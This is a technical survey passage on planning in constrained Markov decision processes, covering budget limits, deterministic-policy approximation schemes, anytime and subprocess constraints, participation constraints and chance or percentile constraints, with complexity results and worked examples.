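*Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2011) studies agents that need equipment to act. Resources such as vehicles enable certain actions without being used up, and each agent has limited capacity for them. In the running example, a delivery agent earns more from appliances than from furniture, but appliances wear out the truck, which has a 10% chance of failing per year after the first year. With no limit on equipment, the best policy is to deliver appliances in the first year and service the truck in the second.

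When an agent can carry only a limited amount of equipment, whether a truck is worth its space may depend on whether the agent also has the tools to service it, so the planner has to compare whole sets of equipment. Dolgov and Durfee show that finding the best policy is NP-complete. Randomizing doesn't make this problem easier, as it does with a budget on expected cost, because the agent can't carry part of a truck, and once the equipment is fixed, the remaining problem is an ordinary MDP with a deterministic optimal policy. If the three knapsack items were tools that had to fit into a van with a capacity of 50, the best value would be 220 for every kind of policy.

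Savas and colleagues study an agent that minimizes discounted cost among the policies that maximize its probability of reaching a goal. If randomized policies are allowed, there may be no best policy. In their example, the agent can wait for free or move to the goal at a cost of 1. If it moves with probability δ at each step, it eventually reaches the goal with probability one, at an expected cost of δ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). At γ = 0.99, this is 0.50 for δ = 0.01 and 0.01 for δ = 0.0001. Waiting longer lowers the cost of any policy that reaches the goal, but an agent that waits forever never gets there. An efficient method can still find a randomized stationary policy whose cost is within any chosen distance of the infimum.

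A best stationary deterministic policy always exists because there are only finitely many. But Savas and colleagues prove that deciding whether one of them stays below a given cost is NP-complete. Their proof uses a road network in which the only cost falls on the final move to the destination. Discounting reduces this cost the later the move comes. A stationary deterministic policy that visits a town twice never arrives, so the latest possible arrival comes after visiting every town exactly once. The cost limit can be set so that a policy meets it only by following such a path.

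### Exact methods

The standard exact method adds yes-or-no variables to the linear program for expected cost. For every state s and action a, a variable Δ(s, a) equals 1 if the policy uses that action and 0 if not. The extra constraints are

$$x(s,a)\le M\,\Delta(s,a),\qquad \sum_a\Delta(s,a)\le 1,\qquad \Delta(s,a)\in\{0,1\},$$

where x is the occupancy measure and M is a constant at least as large as any entry of x. The first constraint forces x(s, a) to zero when the policy does not use the action, and the second allows one action per state. The result is a mixed-integer linear program. In a discounted model all entries of x together sum to 1/(1 − γ), so M = 100 is enough at γ = 0.99.

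Solvers for such programs usually start by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. In the knapsack example, this gives the randomized optimum of 240, with item 3 taken two-thirds of the time. The solver then considers leaving item 3 and taking it as separate cases. Leaving it earns at most 160. If the policy takes it, the relaxed optimum is 230, with item 1 and half of item 2 also taken, so the solver splits this case on item 2. Taking item 2 gives 220 and leaving it gives 180. Since no remaining case can exceed 220, the search ends after five linear programs. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially.

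The search can often be much shorter than that. Dolgov and Durfee use a mixed-integer program to divide resources among many agents and plan for all of them at once. The program finds optimal solutions in minutes to problems where a straightforward method would have the agents enumerate up to 2^100 sets of resources.

The constant M can be hard to choose in undiscounted problems. In the program of Savas and colleagues, it must exceed the largest expected number of steps that any admissible policy takes to reach the goal, and computing that number is itself NP-hard. The number of states is large enough when moves are deterministic, and otherwise they use a large multiple of it. Too small an M may exclude the best policy, while too large an M makes solver rounding a problem. With M at a million, a solver that accepts 0.000001 as zero allows the policy to take a "forbidden" action once per run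 on average.

For larger models, Savas and colleagues discount the cost in each state as if the agent had reached it at the earliest possible step. They find an optimal deterministic policy for this modified problem by solving two linear programs, and they bound how far that policy can be from the true optimum.

McMahan lists another exact approach, a forward search over policies guided by the dual problem. The knapsack example shows how prices can shorten a search. At the optimal price of 4 per unit of weight, items 1 and 2 are each worth 20 more than the price of their weight, item 3 is worth exactly the price of its weight, and the budget contributes 4 × 50 = 200. So no policy within the budget can earn more than 240, and one that leaves out item 1 or item 2 can't earn more than 220. Once the search has found a policy that earns 220, only a policy that takes both items 1 and 2 could beat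 it. There are two such policies, but one earns only 160 and the other exceeds the budget.

### An approximation scheme that keeps the budget

McMahan's 2024 fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) finds a deterministic policy whose reward is within any chosen error ε of the best deterministic policy's, without exceeding the budget. Earlier methods were slow, could exceed the budget, or needed strong assumptions such as a constant horizon.

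The scheme first swaps the objective and the constraint. For each of many reward levels, it looks for the lowest expected cost among policies that earn at least that reward, then picks the highest level whose cost fits the budget. This swap allows the scheme to round only the rewards.

The planner then adds a value demand to the state. In the augmented state (s, v), the agent must earn at least v on average from there on. To meet the demand, it chooses an action a and also a new demand v_{s′} for each possible next state s′, such that

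$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ \ge\ v.$$

After the last step, the agent has met its demand only if the demand is zero or less. If C_h(s, v) is the lowest expected cost of meeting demand v from state s at step h, then

$$C_h(s,v)=\min_{a,\,(v_{s'})}\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,C_{h+1}(s',v_{s'})\Big],$$

where the minimum runs over all choices that satisfy the inequality. Backward induction works again because the demand that the agent receives in one branch already accounts for the others.

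In the knapsack example, the start state can meet a demand of 220 by passing a demand of 0 to item 1, 300 to item 2 and 360 to item 3. These average 220, and the expected cost is (0 + 60 + 90)/3 = 50. Any higher demand requires all three items, which raises the expected cost to 60, so 220 is the highest demand the budget can cover.

Choosing the demands for the next states is itself a knapsack problem, even if each state has only two possible demands. The scheme therefore handles the next states one at a time instead of searching over all combinations of demands. It keeps a running total of the reward promised so far and, for each total, computes the lowest-cost way to choose the remaining demands.

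The number of different totals could still be exponential, so the scheme rounds both the demands and the running totals down to multiples of

$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon}{H(S+1)+1}.$$

The scheme also relaxes each demand slightly to allow for the rounding. Looser demands can only lower the cost of meeting them, so the scheme finds a deterministic policy that satisfies the budget whenever one exists, and otherwise reports that none does. The lost reward adds up over H steps and up to S next states, but δ is small enough to keep the total loss below ε.

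The guarantee of absolute error ε requires rewards of moderate size, because no efficient algorithm solves the knapsack problem to a fixed absolute error when the values are large. For non-negative rewards, McMahan gives a second version that rounds to powers of a fixed number instead of multiples. It achieves at least 1 − ε times the optimum, and its running time depends on the largest reward only through its logarithm.

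### The running time in numbers

The running time of the first version is of order H⁷S⁵A·r_max³/ε³, where r_max is the largest reward in absolute value. For a small model with 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, the grid spacing δ is about 0.0001, which gives about 200,000 possible demands between −10 and 10. The formula gives 10^21 operations, or about 32,000 years at a billion operations per second. Planning for reward alone in the same model takes about a million operations, or a thousandth of a second.

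McMahan's faster variant tracks how much of the demand remains instead of how much reward the agent has promised. A single table then covers every demand in a state, and the running time falls to the order of H⁵S⁴A·r_max²/ε². The same model then takes 10^16 operations, or about four months. Halving the error multiplies the time by four, compared with eight for the original.

The bound is worse for discounted problems. The scheme cuts them off once the remaining rewards are negligible, and at γ = 0.99 these take about 690 steps to fall below 0.1. With 100 states and 10 actions, the bound for the faster variant then exceeds 10^25. The cut-off also requires every state to have a zero-cost action, so that the agent can stay within the budget afterwards.

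These bounds assume that every action can lead to every state. Most real models are sparser, and the rounding errors add up only over the possible next states. If each action has at most three possible outcomes, the same analysis allows a grid spacing of 0.0024 for the ten-step model, which leaves about 8,000 demands. The faster variant then needs a few trillion operations, which takes about an hour. For a dense model with a long horizon, it is usually better to solve a mixed-integer program, or to solve the linear program, remove its random choice, and check the resulting gap.

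### What the scheme leaves open

McMahan presents the scheme as settling whether an efficient algorithm can approximate the best deterministic policy under a limit on expected cost, a question that had been open for nearly 25 years, since Feinberg's proof. The scheme works for policies that may use memory, which the agent needs to track the current demand because that demand depends on the random events so far. For stationary policies, no scheme with the same guarantee exists unless P = NP, because such a scheme could decide whether a road network has a Hamiltonian cycle. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, find a similar divide for randomized policies when a cost limit must hold after every history.

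Memory also weakens the case for determinism. The courier's best deterministic plan within 0.15 expected accidents beats every such plan without memory only because it bases a later choice on whether the first trip had an accident, in place of the random choice that determinism rules out. Value demands can have the same effect throughout a model, so the agent may act differently on two visits to the same state at the same step. The full policy table for the ten-step model has about 200 million entries. Someone who wants a deterministic policy they can inspect may therefore prefer a stationary one from a mixed-integer program, even if it earns less.

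The 2024 scheme handles one budget at a time. It also covers limits that must hold on every run. With two limits, even finding a deterministic policy that meets both is NP-hard. Suppose the agent lands in one of several states with equal probability, and in each it must assign a job to one of two machines. If each machine may carry at most half the expected workload, a deterministic policy has to split the total workload exactly in half. Deciding whether such a split exists is a classic NP-complete problem. Jobs of size 10, 20 and 30 can be split evenly, but jobs of size 10, 20 and 40 can't. A randomized policy can meet both limits in either case by flipping a fair coin for each job.

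*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore allows small violations. Its algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best policy within the budgets and exceeds each budget by at most a chosen error. For the jobs of size 10, 20 and 40, an allowed excess of 5 over the limit of 35 is enough, since one machine can take the largest job and the other the remaining two. The method gives the first polynomial-time approximation for deterministic policies under several limits on expected cost, and it can also combine limits of different types. McMahan's example is a vehicle that must act deterministically, never run out of fuel, limit its expected CO2 emissions and cap the risk of wear. McMahan also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can give a better guarantee for this whole class of problems unless P = NP. The 2024 scheme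 can keep a single budget exactly, but whether a much faster scheme exists for that case remains open.

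## Limits that must hold on every run or after every history

A limit on expected cost lets a policy offset bad runs with good ones, as with the delivery company that has 150 accidents on one day in a thousand. Three other limits restrict this offsetting. An almost-sure limit keeps the cost of every run within a budget B at the end of the run, and an anytime limit keeps it within B at every step. A subprocess limit keeps the expected future cost within a bound θ(s) after every history the policy can reach, where s is the current state.

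If c_t is the cost at step t, and h is a history that ends in state s at step t, the three conditions are

$$\mathbb P\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{H}c_i\le B\Big]=1,\qquad \mathbb P\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i\le B\ \text{for all }k\Big]=1,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j\ge 0}\gamma^{j}c_{t+j}\,\Big|\,h\Big]\le\theta(s).$$

Almost-sure and anytime limits apply to each run separately and count the cost already accumulated, whereas a subprocess limit ignores past costs and applies to the expected future cost.

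### Planning with the accumulated cost

Suppose no run of the courier may have more than one accident. The courier does best by making the first trip fast, and the second fast only if the first had no accident. This plan earns 19.6 with 0.19 expected accidents, more than the earlier budget of 0.15 allows, so a limit on every run isn't always stricter than a limit on the average. A courier that doesn't record its accidents can earn only 16, because it has to make one trip slowly.

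McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the first step is equally likely to cost nothing or the whole budget, and the second step offers a reward x that costs the whole budget. An agent that tracks its spending collects x in half of all runs, while one that doesn't must always decline to be sure of staying within budget. A policy that meets the budget only on average can accept half the time, but it then spends twice the budget in a quarter of all runs.

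The remedy is to plan over augmented states (s, c), where c is the accumulated cost. McMahan and Zhu's procedure makes two passes. The forward pass starts from the initial state with cost 0 and lists the reachable pairs, allowing an action only if none of its possible costs would take the total over the budget. The backward pass runs ordinary backward induction over these pairs. It gives any pair with no allowed action a value of minus infinity, which rules out every action that could lead to that pair.

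For the courier, the forward pass lists two pairs before the second trip, one with no accident and one with a single accident, and forbids the fast trip after an accident. The first pair is worth 10 and the second 6. Going fast first is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 19.6, and going slowly first is worth 16. The resulting policy is deterministic, and an agent that re-plans midway from its current pair gets the same plan.

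For an almost-sure limit, the planner checks the budget only at the last step, so it must also keep pairs whose accumulated cost is over the budget. A later negative cost, such as refueling, can bring the total back down.

The running time is of order H·S²·A·n·D, where n is the number of different costs an action can have and D is the largest number of different accumulated costs at any step. If costs are non-negative whole numbers, D is at most B + 1, so the method is pseudo-polynomial. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps, a fixed cost for each action and a budget of 1,000 euros, the planner needs about 10^12 operations, which take about 17 minutes at a billion operations per second. If costs are counted in cents instead of euros, D can be about 100 times larger, and the same problem can take more than a day.

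### Large budgets and several limits

Randomizing doesn't help when the limit must hold on every run, although it makes planning easy under a limit on expected cost. If a randomized policy never exceeds the budget, neither does a deterministic policy that always picks one of the actions the randomized policy might take. Picking the best of these actions each time gives at least as much expected reward.

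This lets McMahan and Zhu encode the knapsack problem in a single-state model. At each step, the agent takes or leaves one item, and the budget is the knapsack's capacity. Planning under one anytime limit is therefore NP-hard, even for policies that may randomize. Linear programming fails because the best reward can jump when the budget changes slightly. If the courier's limit falls from 1 accident to 0.99, its best pay drops from 19.6 to 12.

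Finding even one policy that meets two anytime limits is NP-hard. The proof again uses the problem of splitting jobs evenly between two machines. For jobs of size 10, 20 and 40, coin flips no longer help, because every outcome overloads one machine. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a small fraction of the best reward, because it would first have to find a policy that meets both limits.

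Small costs and budgets still make planning easier when there are two limits. With two budgets of 1,000, the planner has to distinguish about a million combinations of accumulated costs. Small numbers stop helping once the number of limits can grow with the model, because 3-SAT can then be written as a planning problem. 3-SAT is the NP-hard problem of making a list of variables true or false so that every clause of a formula, such as "x or y or not z", has at least one true part. In the planning version, the agent sets one variable per step, and each clause has its own cost, which rises by 1 whenever one of its parts becomes false. If each clause has a budget of 2, an admissible policy exists only if the formula can be satisfied, and no number in the model is larger than 2.

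### Rounding the accumulated cost

When a single budget is large, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/H before adding it to the record, where ε is the allowed excess. After H steps, the record falls short of the true cost by at most ε. Every policy that meets the true limit also meets the rounded one, so the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the true limit and exceeds the budget by at most ε.

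In the model with 1,000 states, allowing costs to exceed the budget by 1% requires about 10,000 cost levels and about three hours of computing, whether costs are measured in euros or in cents. The running time is guaranteed to be polynomial only if the largest cost is at most a moderate multiple of the budget. If the largest cost is higher and costs can also be negative, the problem stays NP-hard even with an allowed excess.

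To stay within the true budget, the planner can run the same method with a budget reduced by ε, but the guarantee is then relative to the best reward under the reduced budget, which can be much lower, as the courier's drop from 19.6 to 12 shows. McMahan's approximation scheme for deterministic policies avoids this problem by rounding rewards instead. It covers a single almost-sure or anytime limit.

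McMahan and Zhu tested their methods on the one-state knapsack model with random rewards and costs. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The rounding method, when allowed to exceed the budget by 10%, took about two seconds for 100 steps. The version that stays within the budget reached the optimum in nearly every trial small enough to check. Random costs are a favourable test, though, because a slightly smaller budget rarely rules out all the good combinations.

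### Expected future cost after every history

Limits on every run are too strict when no policy can exclude an accident entirely. Gan and Mandal study subprocess limits for such cases. In one of their examples, a robot that reaches a crowded area must have an acceptable collision risk from that point on, as well as a low average risk over the whole journey.

A subprocess limit closes two loopholes in a limit on discounted expected cost. An agent can no longer meet the limit by postponing an accident for 500 steps, because the expected future cost rises to nearly a full accident as the time approaches. It also can't offset a disastrous day with many safe ones if the history shows that the disastrous one has begun. But a bound of 0.15 can still permit a single action that causes 150 accidents with probability 0.001, because its expected cost is only 0.15. Past costs don't count either, so with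 γ = 0.99 the same bound allows 0.0015 expected accidents per step forever, which adds up to 15 over 10,000 steps.

These limits can make memory necessary. In Gan and Mandal's four-state example, the process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, moves to state 3 and then ends in a terminal state. In state 3, the agent can do nothing, or it can earn 1 at a cost of 1. The bound on expected future cost is 0 in state 1, and 1 in states 2 and 3. A stationary policy that ever takes the reward in state 3 violates the bound in state 1, so every stationary policy that meets the bounds earns nothing. A policy that takes the reward only after starting in state 2 meets every bound and earns γ/2 in expectation.

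### Why the best stationary policy is hard to find

Accepting this loss to get a simpler policy still leaves a hard problem. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a near-optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, including when the policy may slightly exceed each bound. Their proof starts from the known result that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which, say, at most 90% of the clauses can be true at once.

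In the constructed model, the agent lands in a random clause, chooses one of its three parts and moves to that part's variable. There it either does nothing or earns 1 at a cost of 1. If the part doesn't contain "not", the agent earns γ at a cost of γ when it leaves the part, and the cost bound of γ then forbids any further cost. If the part contains "not", the agent earns nothing unless it takes the reward at the variable.

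A stationary policy must act the same way at a variable no matter which clause led there, so its choices amount to one assignment of true and false to the variables. It earns the full reward, γ³, only if this assignment satisfies every clause. At γ = 0.99, the full reward is about 0.97, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within 0.038 of the best stationary policy, even if it may exceed each bound by 0.019.

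A policy with memory earns the full reward on every such formula, satisfiable or not. It remembers which part of a clause it chose and acts accordingly at the variable, so its choices in different clauses don't have to agree.

Forbidding memory thus makes the problem hard here, and a larger class of policies can be easier to optimize over. If two history-dependent policies meet the bounds, an agent that flips a coin at the start to choose between them also meets the bounds, so the achievable pairs of expected reward and expected cost form a convex set. Stationary policies cannot be mixed this way, since the agent would have to remember the result of the coin flip.

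### Value-set iteration

The number of histories grows exponentially with time, so a planner can't write down a history-dependent policy as a table. Gan and Mandal's method, value-set iteration, instead computes for each state the set of pairs (R, C) that admissible policies can achieve from that state, where R is the expected future reward and C is the expected future cost.

1. Give every state a square of pairs that is certain to be large enough. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, both coordinates run from −1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ).
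2. In each state s, keep a pair only if C ≤ θ(s) and one step can produce it. This means that there are action probabilities π(a), and a pair w(a, s′) from the current set of each possible next state s′, such that

$$(R,C)=\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[\big(r(s,a),c(s,a)\big)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(a,s')\Big].$$

3. Repeat the second step until the sets stop changing.

The sets only shrink and never lose an achievable pair. They must start too large because empty sets also satisfy the stopping condition and because the usual convergence argument for value iteration, that each sweep shrinks the error by a fixed factor, does not apply.

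Exact sets can become too complicated to store, so the planner rounds them outward to a grid. Each iteration either removes a grid point from some state's set or is the last, which limits the number of iterations. The planner solves a linear program to determine whether a grid point stays.

The agent's first target is the pair with the highest reward in the initial state's set. Another linear program splits the target into action probabilities and a new target for each possible outcome. The agent draws an action, observes the next state and switches to the target for that outcome. It has to remember only its current target, however long the history. In the four-state example, the target in state 3 is (0, 0) if the run started in state 1 and (1, 1) if it started in state 2.

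An agent that forgets its target and re-plans in state 3 will always take the reward, because the bound there is 1. This breaks the bound that applied in state 1. An agent under subprocess limits must therefore remember its target, just as an agent under an anytime limit must remember its past costs.

For a fixed discount factor, the method runs in time polynomial in the input size, 1/ε and 1/δ. It comes within ε of the best admissible reward and may exceed each bound by up to δ. Lowering every bound by δ in advance would remove the excess, but it can leave no admissible policy. This would happen in the four-state example, where the cost can't fall below 0.

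The grid spacing is (1 − γ) times the smaller of ε and δ/2. With ε = δ = 0.1, the grid has about 16 million points per state at γ = 0.9 and about 160 billion at γ = 0.99. Each additional cost adds a dimension to the grid. Gan and Mandal's implementation avoids checking every point by using a mixed-integer program to search for the corners of each set. They report a run with four states and five actions that finished after 37 rounds, but this is little evidence of how the method would perform on larger models.

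### Customers who may leave

*Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2022) studies a closely related problem. A provider, such as a cable network, chooses all the actions, but its customer leaves as soon as the customer's expected future utility becomes negative. The provider maximizes its own reward while keeping that utility nonnegative after every history.

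The provider's best policy may need both memory and randomness. In one example, the best policy earns 1/2 by choosing between two actions with equal probability, while every admissible deterministic policy earns 0. A second example has the same gap between policies with and without memory.

Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, again by reduction from the knapsack problem. The customer pays a fee at the start and then moves to the state of a randomly chosen item, where the provider may take the item at the customer's expense. The customer stays only if the total weight of the items the provider would take does not exceed the capacity.

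Zhang and colleagues find an exact optimum in polynomial time for a finite horizon if the provider may use both memory and randomness. For each state, a curve gives the highest reward the provider can earn when the customer's expected utility is exactly x. The curve is concave but can have exponentially many straight pieces, so the algorithm computes only selected points. It works from the last state to the first and finds the height of each curve at x = 0, where the customer is just willing to stay.

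To find this height, the algorithm adds the customer's utility, multiplied by a weight, to the provider's reward and solves the resulting problem by backward induction. Wherever a later state would leave the customer with negative utility, it substitutes the point at x = 0 already computed for that state. A binary search then finds the weight at which the customer's utility in the current state crosses zero, and mixing the solutions on either side of that weight makes the utility exactly zero. The weight acts like a Lagrange multiplier, and the mixture replaces the arbitrary tie-breaking that caused problems under a limit on expected cost.

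Subprocess limits turn out to be participation constraints in another notation. Suppose an imaginary customer receives

$$u(s,a)=\theta(s)-c(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\theta(s').$$

When these rewards are summed over time, the bounds from successive steps cancel, so after any history that ends in state s, the customer's expected future utility equals the bound θ(s) minus the expected future cost. The customer therefore stays exactly when the subprocess limit holds. The planner must first remove the states from which no policy can meet the limits.

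For discounted problems, Zhang and colleagues give a version that comes within ε of the optimum in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε). The time bound for value-set iteration grows with 1/ε, so their method has the better guarantee for a single cost and a small error. Value-set iteration extends directly to several costs, but its grid grows exponentially with the number of costs.

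## Limiting the probability of a bad outcome

When no policy can rule out a bad outcome, the planner can still limit its probability. For example, it can require that at most 5% of runs exceed the cost budget, or that at least 90% earn a given total reward. Such requirements come in four forms. Let T be the total reward of a run and C its total cost.

- A chance constraint maximizes expected reward while keeping P[C > B] ≤ δ.
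- A threshold-probability objective maximizes P[T ≥ v] for a fixed target v.
- A percentile constraint demands P[T ≥ v] ≥ α, and the question is whether any policy achieves it.
- A value-at-risk (VaR) objective maximizes a quantile of the total, VaR_α(T) = inf{λ : P[T ≤ λ] ≥ α}.

All four depend on the probability of a single event, so a method for one usually works for the others. For example, a planner who can compute the highest achievable P[T ≥ v] for any target v can find the best VaR by searching over v. Haase and Kiefer similarly use binary search to find the smallest budget that covers the costs with a given probability. They also prove an upper bound from which the search can start, provided that every policy eventually finishes. With 10 states, costs of at most 1 and no transition probability below 0.1, a budget of 300 billion suffices in 95% of runs under any policy. Even from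 such a high starting point, the binary search takes only 39 steps.

### Turning the event into a destination

The standard procedure has three steps.

1. Plan over augmented states (s, c), where c is the cost so far, as for a limit on every run.
2. Mark the pairs that count as bad, which are those with c > B at the end of the run. If costs can't be negative, a single "over budget" level can replace all totals above B.
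3. Solve the larger MDP, in which the bad event now consists of reaching a marked pair.

For a threshold objective, the third step is backward induction on probabilities. If p_n(s, c) is the best probability of staying within budget with n steps to go, then

$$p_n(s,c)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_{n-1}\big(s',\,c+c(s,a)\big),\qquad p_0(s,c)=\mathbf 1\{c\le B\}.$$

The optimal policy is deterministic but depends on the total cost so far. Haase and Kiefer give an example with a budget of 5. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 6 or 1 with equal probability. Always choosing the same action keeps the total within budget half the time. Choosing the certain cost after a first step of 1, and the gamble after a first step of 3, keeps it within budget three quarters of the time.

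To enforce a chance constraint, the planner assigns a cost of 1 to entering a marked pair. The expected cost is then the probability of the bad event, so the planner can solve the larger MDP with the linear program for expected costs. If the budget applies at every step, the planner must assign this cost only the first time the budget is exceeded. Otherwise the program limits the expected number of steps spent over budget.

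The difficulty depends on the size of the record. If the bad event is entering a dangerous state, one extra bit is enough, and the problem stays easy for randomized policies. If the event is exceeding a cost budget, the record needs one level for every possible total. In the earlier model with 1,000 states and a budget of 1,000 euros, the threshold objective takes about 17 minutes, the same as a limit on every run. The linear program for the chance constraint would have a billion variables, so it's better to assign a penalty to the bad event and run backward induction for about twenty penalty values, which takes less than six hours. A weighted coin flip before each run then chooses between the policies found for the penalties just above and below the right one, as under a limit on expected cost.

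### The courier with nothing left to lose

Suppose the courier may have an accident in at most 15% of its runs. The record is one bit, which shows whether an accident has happened yet. Of the six deterministic plans, one has an accident probability of 0, three have 0.1 and two have 0.19. The best plan within the limit goes fast again only after an accident, and it earns 16.4. The same plan is best under a limit of 0.15 expected accidents.

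Randomizing raises the expected pay to 18.4. The courier still goes fast on the first trip and after an accident, but after a safe first trip it goes fast with probability 5/9. The probability of any accident is 0.1 + 0.9 × 5/9 × 0.1 = 0.15, and the expected pay is 10 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (6 + 4 × 5/9) = 18.4. This is optimal because, if each run with an accident carries a penalty of 40, no plan has expected pay above 12.4 after the penalty. Any plan that meets the limit of 0.15 therefore has expected pay of at most 12.4 + 40 × 0.15 = 18.4 before the penalty.

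Both plans drive fast exactly when the courier has just crashed. The limit is on the probability of a bad run, and one accident already makes a run bad, so a second accident doesn't count against the limit. The fault is in the requirement, which treats one accident and two accidents as equally bad. A more accurate solver would return the same plan.

Requiring the courier to go slowly after an accident lowers its best pay only from 18.4 to 18 and eliminates the 1% chance of two accidents. Adding a second limit of 0.15 on the expected number of accidents also gives a best pay of 18.

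Threshold objectives have the same fault. An agent that has fallen behind its target will accept any loss for a small chance of catching up, and one that has already secured the target has no reason to earn more. In the example with a budget of 5, the gamble after a high-cost start has an expected cost of 3.5 instead of 3 and can bring the total to 9. A limit on the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) would also account for how bad the worst runs are.

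Judging only the runs that finish is also a mistake. Haase and Kiefer point out that an agent that optimizes its cost conditional on arrival may avoid arriving once the cost has grown too high. The planner should therefore count unfinished runs as failures.

### What an exact answer costs

The running total makes the problem hard when costs are large. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) proves that maximizing the probability of reaching a target total is NP-hard and gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. The paper shows that both results also hold when this probability is a constraint.

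The knapsack problem again shows why. Suppose the agent considers the items in order, and taking item i adds its weight to the cost and ends the run with a small probability proportional to its value. A run that ends this way succeeds if the cost is within budget, and a run that gets past the last item fails. Suppose the earlier items, with values 60, 100 and 120 and weights 10, 20 and 30, have ending probabilities 0.006, 0.01 and 0.012, and the budget is 50. Taking items 2 and 3 succeeds with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.012 = 0.0219. Taking items 1 and 3 gives 0.0179, and taking all three gives only 0.0159, because item 3 brings the cost to 60, which is over budget. Maximizing the probability of success therefore solves the knapsack problem. Randomizing doesn't help, since a mixture of policies never succeeds more often than the best of them.

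Haase and Kiefer determine how much harder than NP the problem can be when costs are non-negative integers written in binary. They ask whether the total cost meets a condition with at least a given probability. The condition may be a single budget or a combination of several, such as "at most 50 but not at most 49". In an acyclic model, no state can recur before the run ends. Any finite-horizon problem with a short horizon can be put in this form by treating each step's states as new ones.

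| Model | Difficulty | With a single budget |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic, no choices to make | PP-complete | Already PP-hard |
| With cycles, no choices to make | In PSPACE, and at least as hard as PosSLP | In PSPACE and PP-hard |
| Acyclic MDP | PSPACE-complete | Already PSPACE-hard |
| General MDP | EXP-complete | In EXP and PSPACE-hard; exact difficulty open |

PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit with addition, subtraction and multiplication produces a positive number. A small circuit can square a number repeatedly, so its output may have exponentially many digits.

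Checking a fixed policy is PP-hard only when the answer must be exact. An approximate answer is usually easy to get, because about 18,500 simulated runs estimate the probability of a bad outcome to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model. Simulation is much less useful for limits such as one failure in a million runs, because 18,500 runs will probably show no failures.

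Choices raise the difficulty to PSPACE because they can alternate with chance. Haase and Kiefer start from a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to add the next number in a list to a sum, and the first player tries to reach a target exactly. With the numbers 3, 2, 2 and 0 and a target of 5, the first player takes the 3, then takes the second 2 only if the opponent skipped the first. If the opponent plays randomly, the first player can win with certainty exactly when it could beat any opponent. To get the same hardness with a single budget, they reuse the method from the knapsack example, in which a small chance of success that grows with the cost makes the agent spend as much as it can without exceeding the budget.

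Recursion over every action and outcome solves the acyclic problem with little memory, because it never goes deeper than the number of states. It can still take exponential time, because thirty steps with costs of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^29 can produce about a billion different totals. With cycles, runs can also be exponentially long, and the best known general method lists all pairs of state and running total.

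It remains open whether planning in a general MDP with a single budget is also EXP-hard. A deadline is the simplest such budget, with every step costing 1. Balaji and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given first action maximizes the chance of arriving by a deadline written in binary is EXP-complete, but they leave open the complexity of deciding whether some policy arrives with at least a given probability. The problem can be much easier when arrival must be certain. Deciding whether the agent can arrive by the deadline with probability 1 is in P, although deciding whether it can arrive at exactly that step with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete.

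Someone who doesn't trust the agent may want to know whether every policy meets the limit. Haase and Kiefer show that answering this question has the same complexity as finding one policy that does, for both acyclic and general MDPs.

### Several percentiles at once

A traveller may want to arrive within an hour in half of all cases and within two hours in 95% of them, or to combine a limit on time with one on fuel. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) classifies such combinations. Each limit has its own required probability, which is different from limiting the probability that any of the limits fails.

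The table gives the main cases. "The query" means the list of limits, with their thresholds and probabilities.

| Quantity under the limits | One limit | Several limits on one quantity | Limits on several quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the run reaches a target set | P | Polynomial in the model, exponential in the query; PSPACE-hard | Does not apply |
| Highest reward in the run | P | P | Polynomial in the model, exponential in the query; PSPACE-hard |
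| Long-run average, judged by its upper limit | P | P | P |
| Long-run average, judged by its lower limit | P | Polynomial in the model, exponential in the query | Polynomial in the model, exponential in the query |
| Non-negative total cost until a target | Polynomial in the model, pseudo-polynomial in the query; PSPACE-hard | The same, if all limits share one target | Polynomial in the model, exponential in the query; PSPACE-hard |
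| Discounted total, within a tolerance ε | Pseudo-polynomial; NP-hard | Pseudo-polynomial in the model and ε, exponential in the query; NP-hard | The same running time; PSPACE-hard |

The upper and lower limits of the long-run average differ only in runs whose average never settles.

The exponential dependence on the query usually comes from what the agent has to remember. With ten separate target sets, it must track which ones it has visited, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 combinations per state. Nested targets avoid this because a run that has earned a reward of 10 has also passed every lower threshold, so one number replaces all the flags. Randour and colleagues note that queries tend to be short and models large, so most of these algorithms could be practical. Their table also shows that, for a single cost budget, the difficulty comes from the size of the budget, since the agent can treat all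 costs above it alike.

The problem is undecidable if the agent acts until it reaches a target and several totals, such as money and fuel, can both rise and fall along the way. This means no algorithm can answer it correctly on every input, even with unlimited time. The running totals have no bound, so the planner may never finish listing the pairs of state and running total. A fixed finite horizon avoids this because only finitely many totals are possible.

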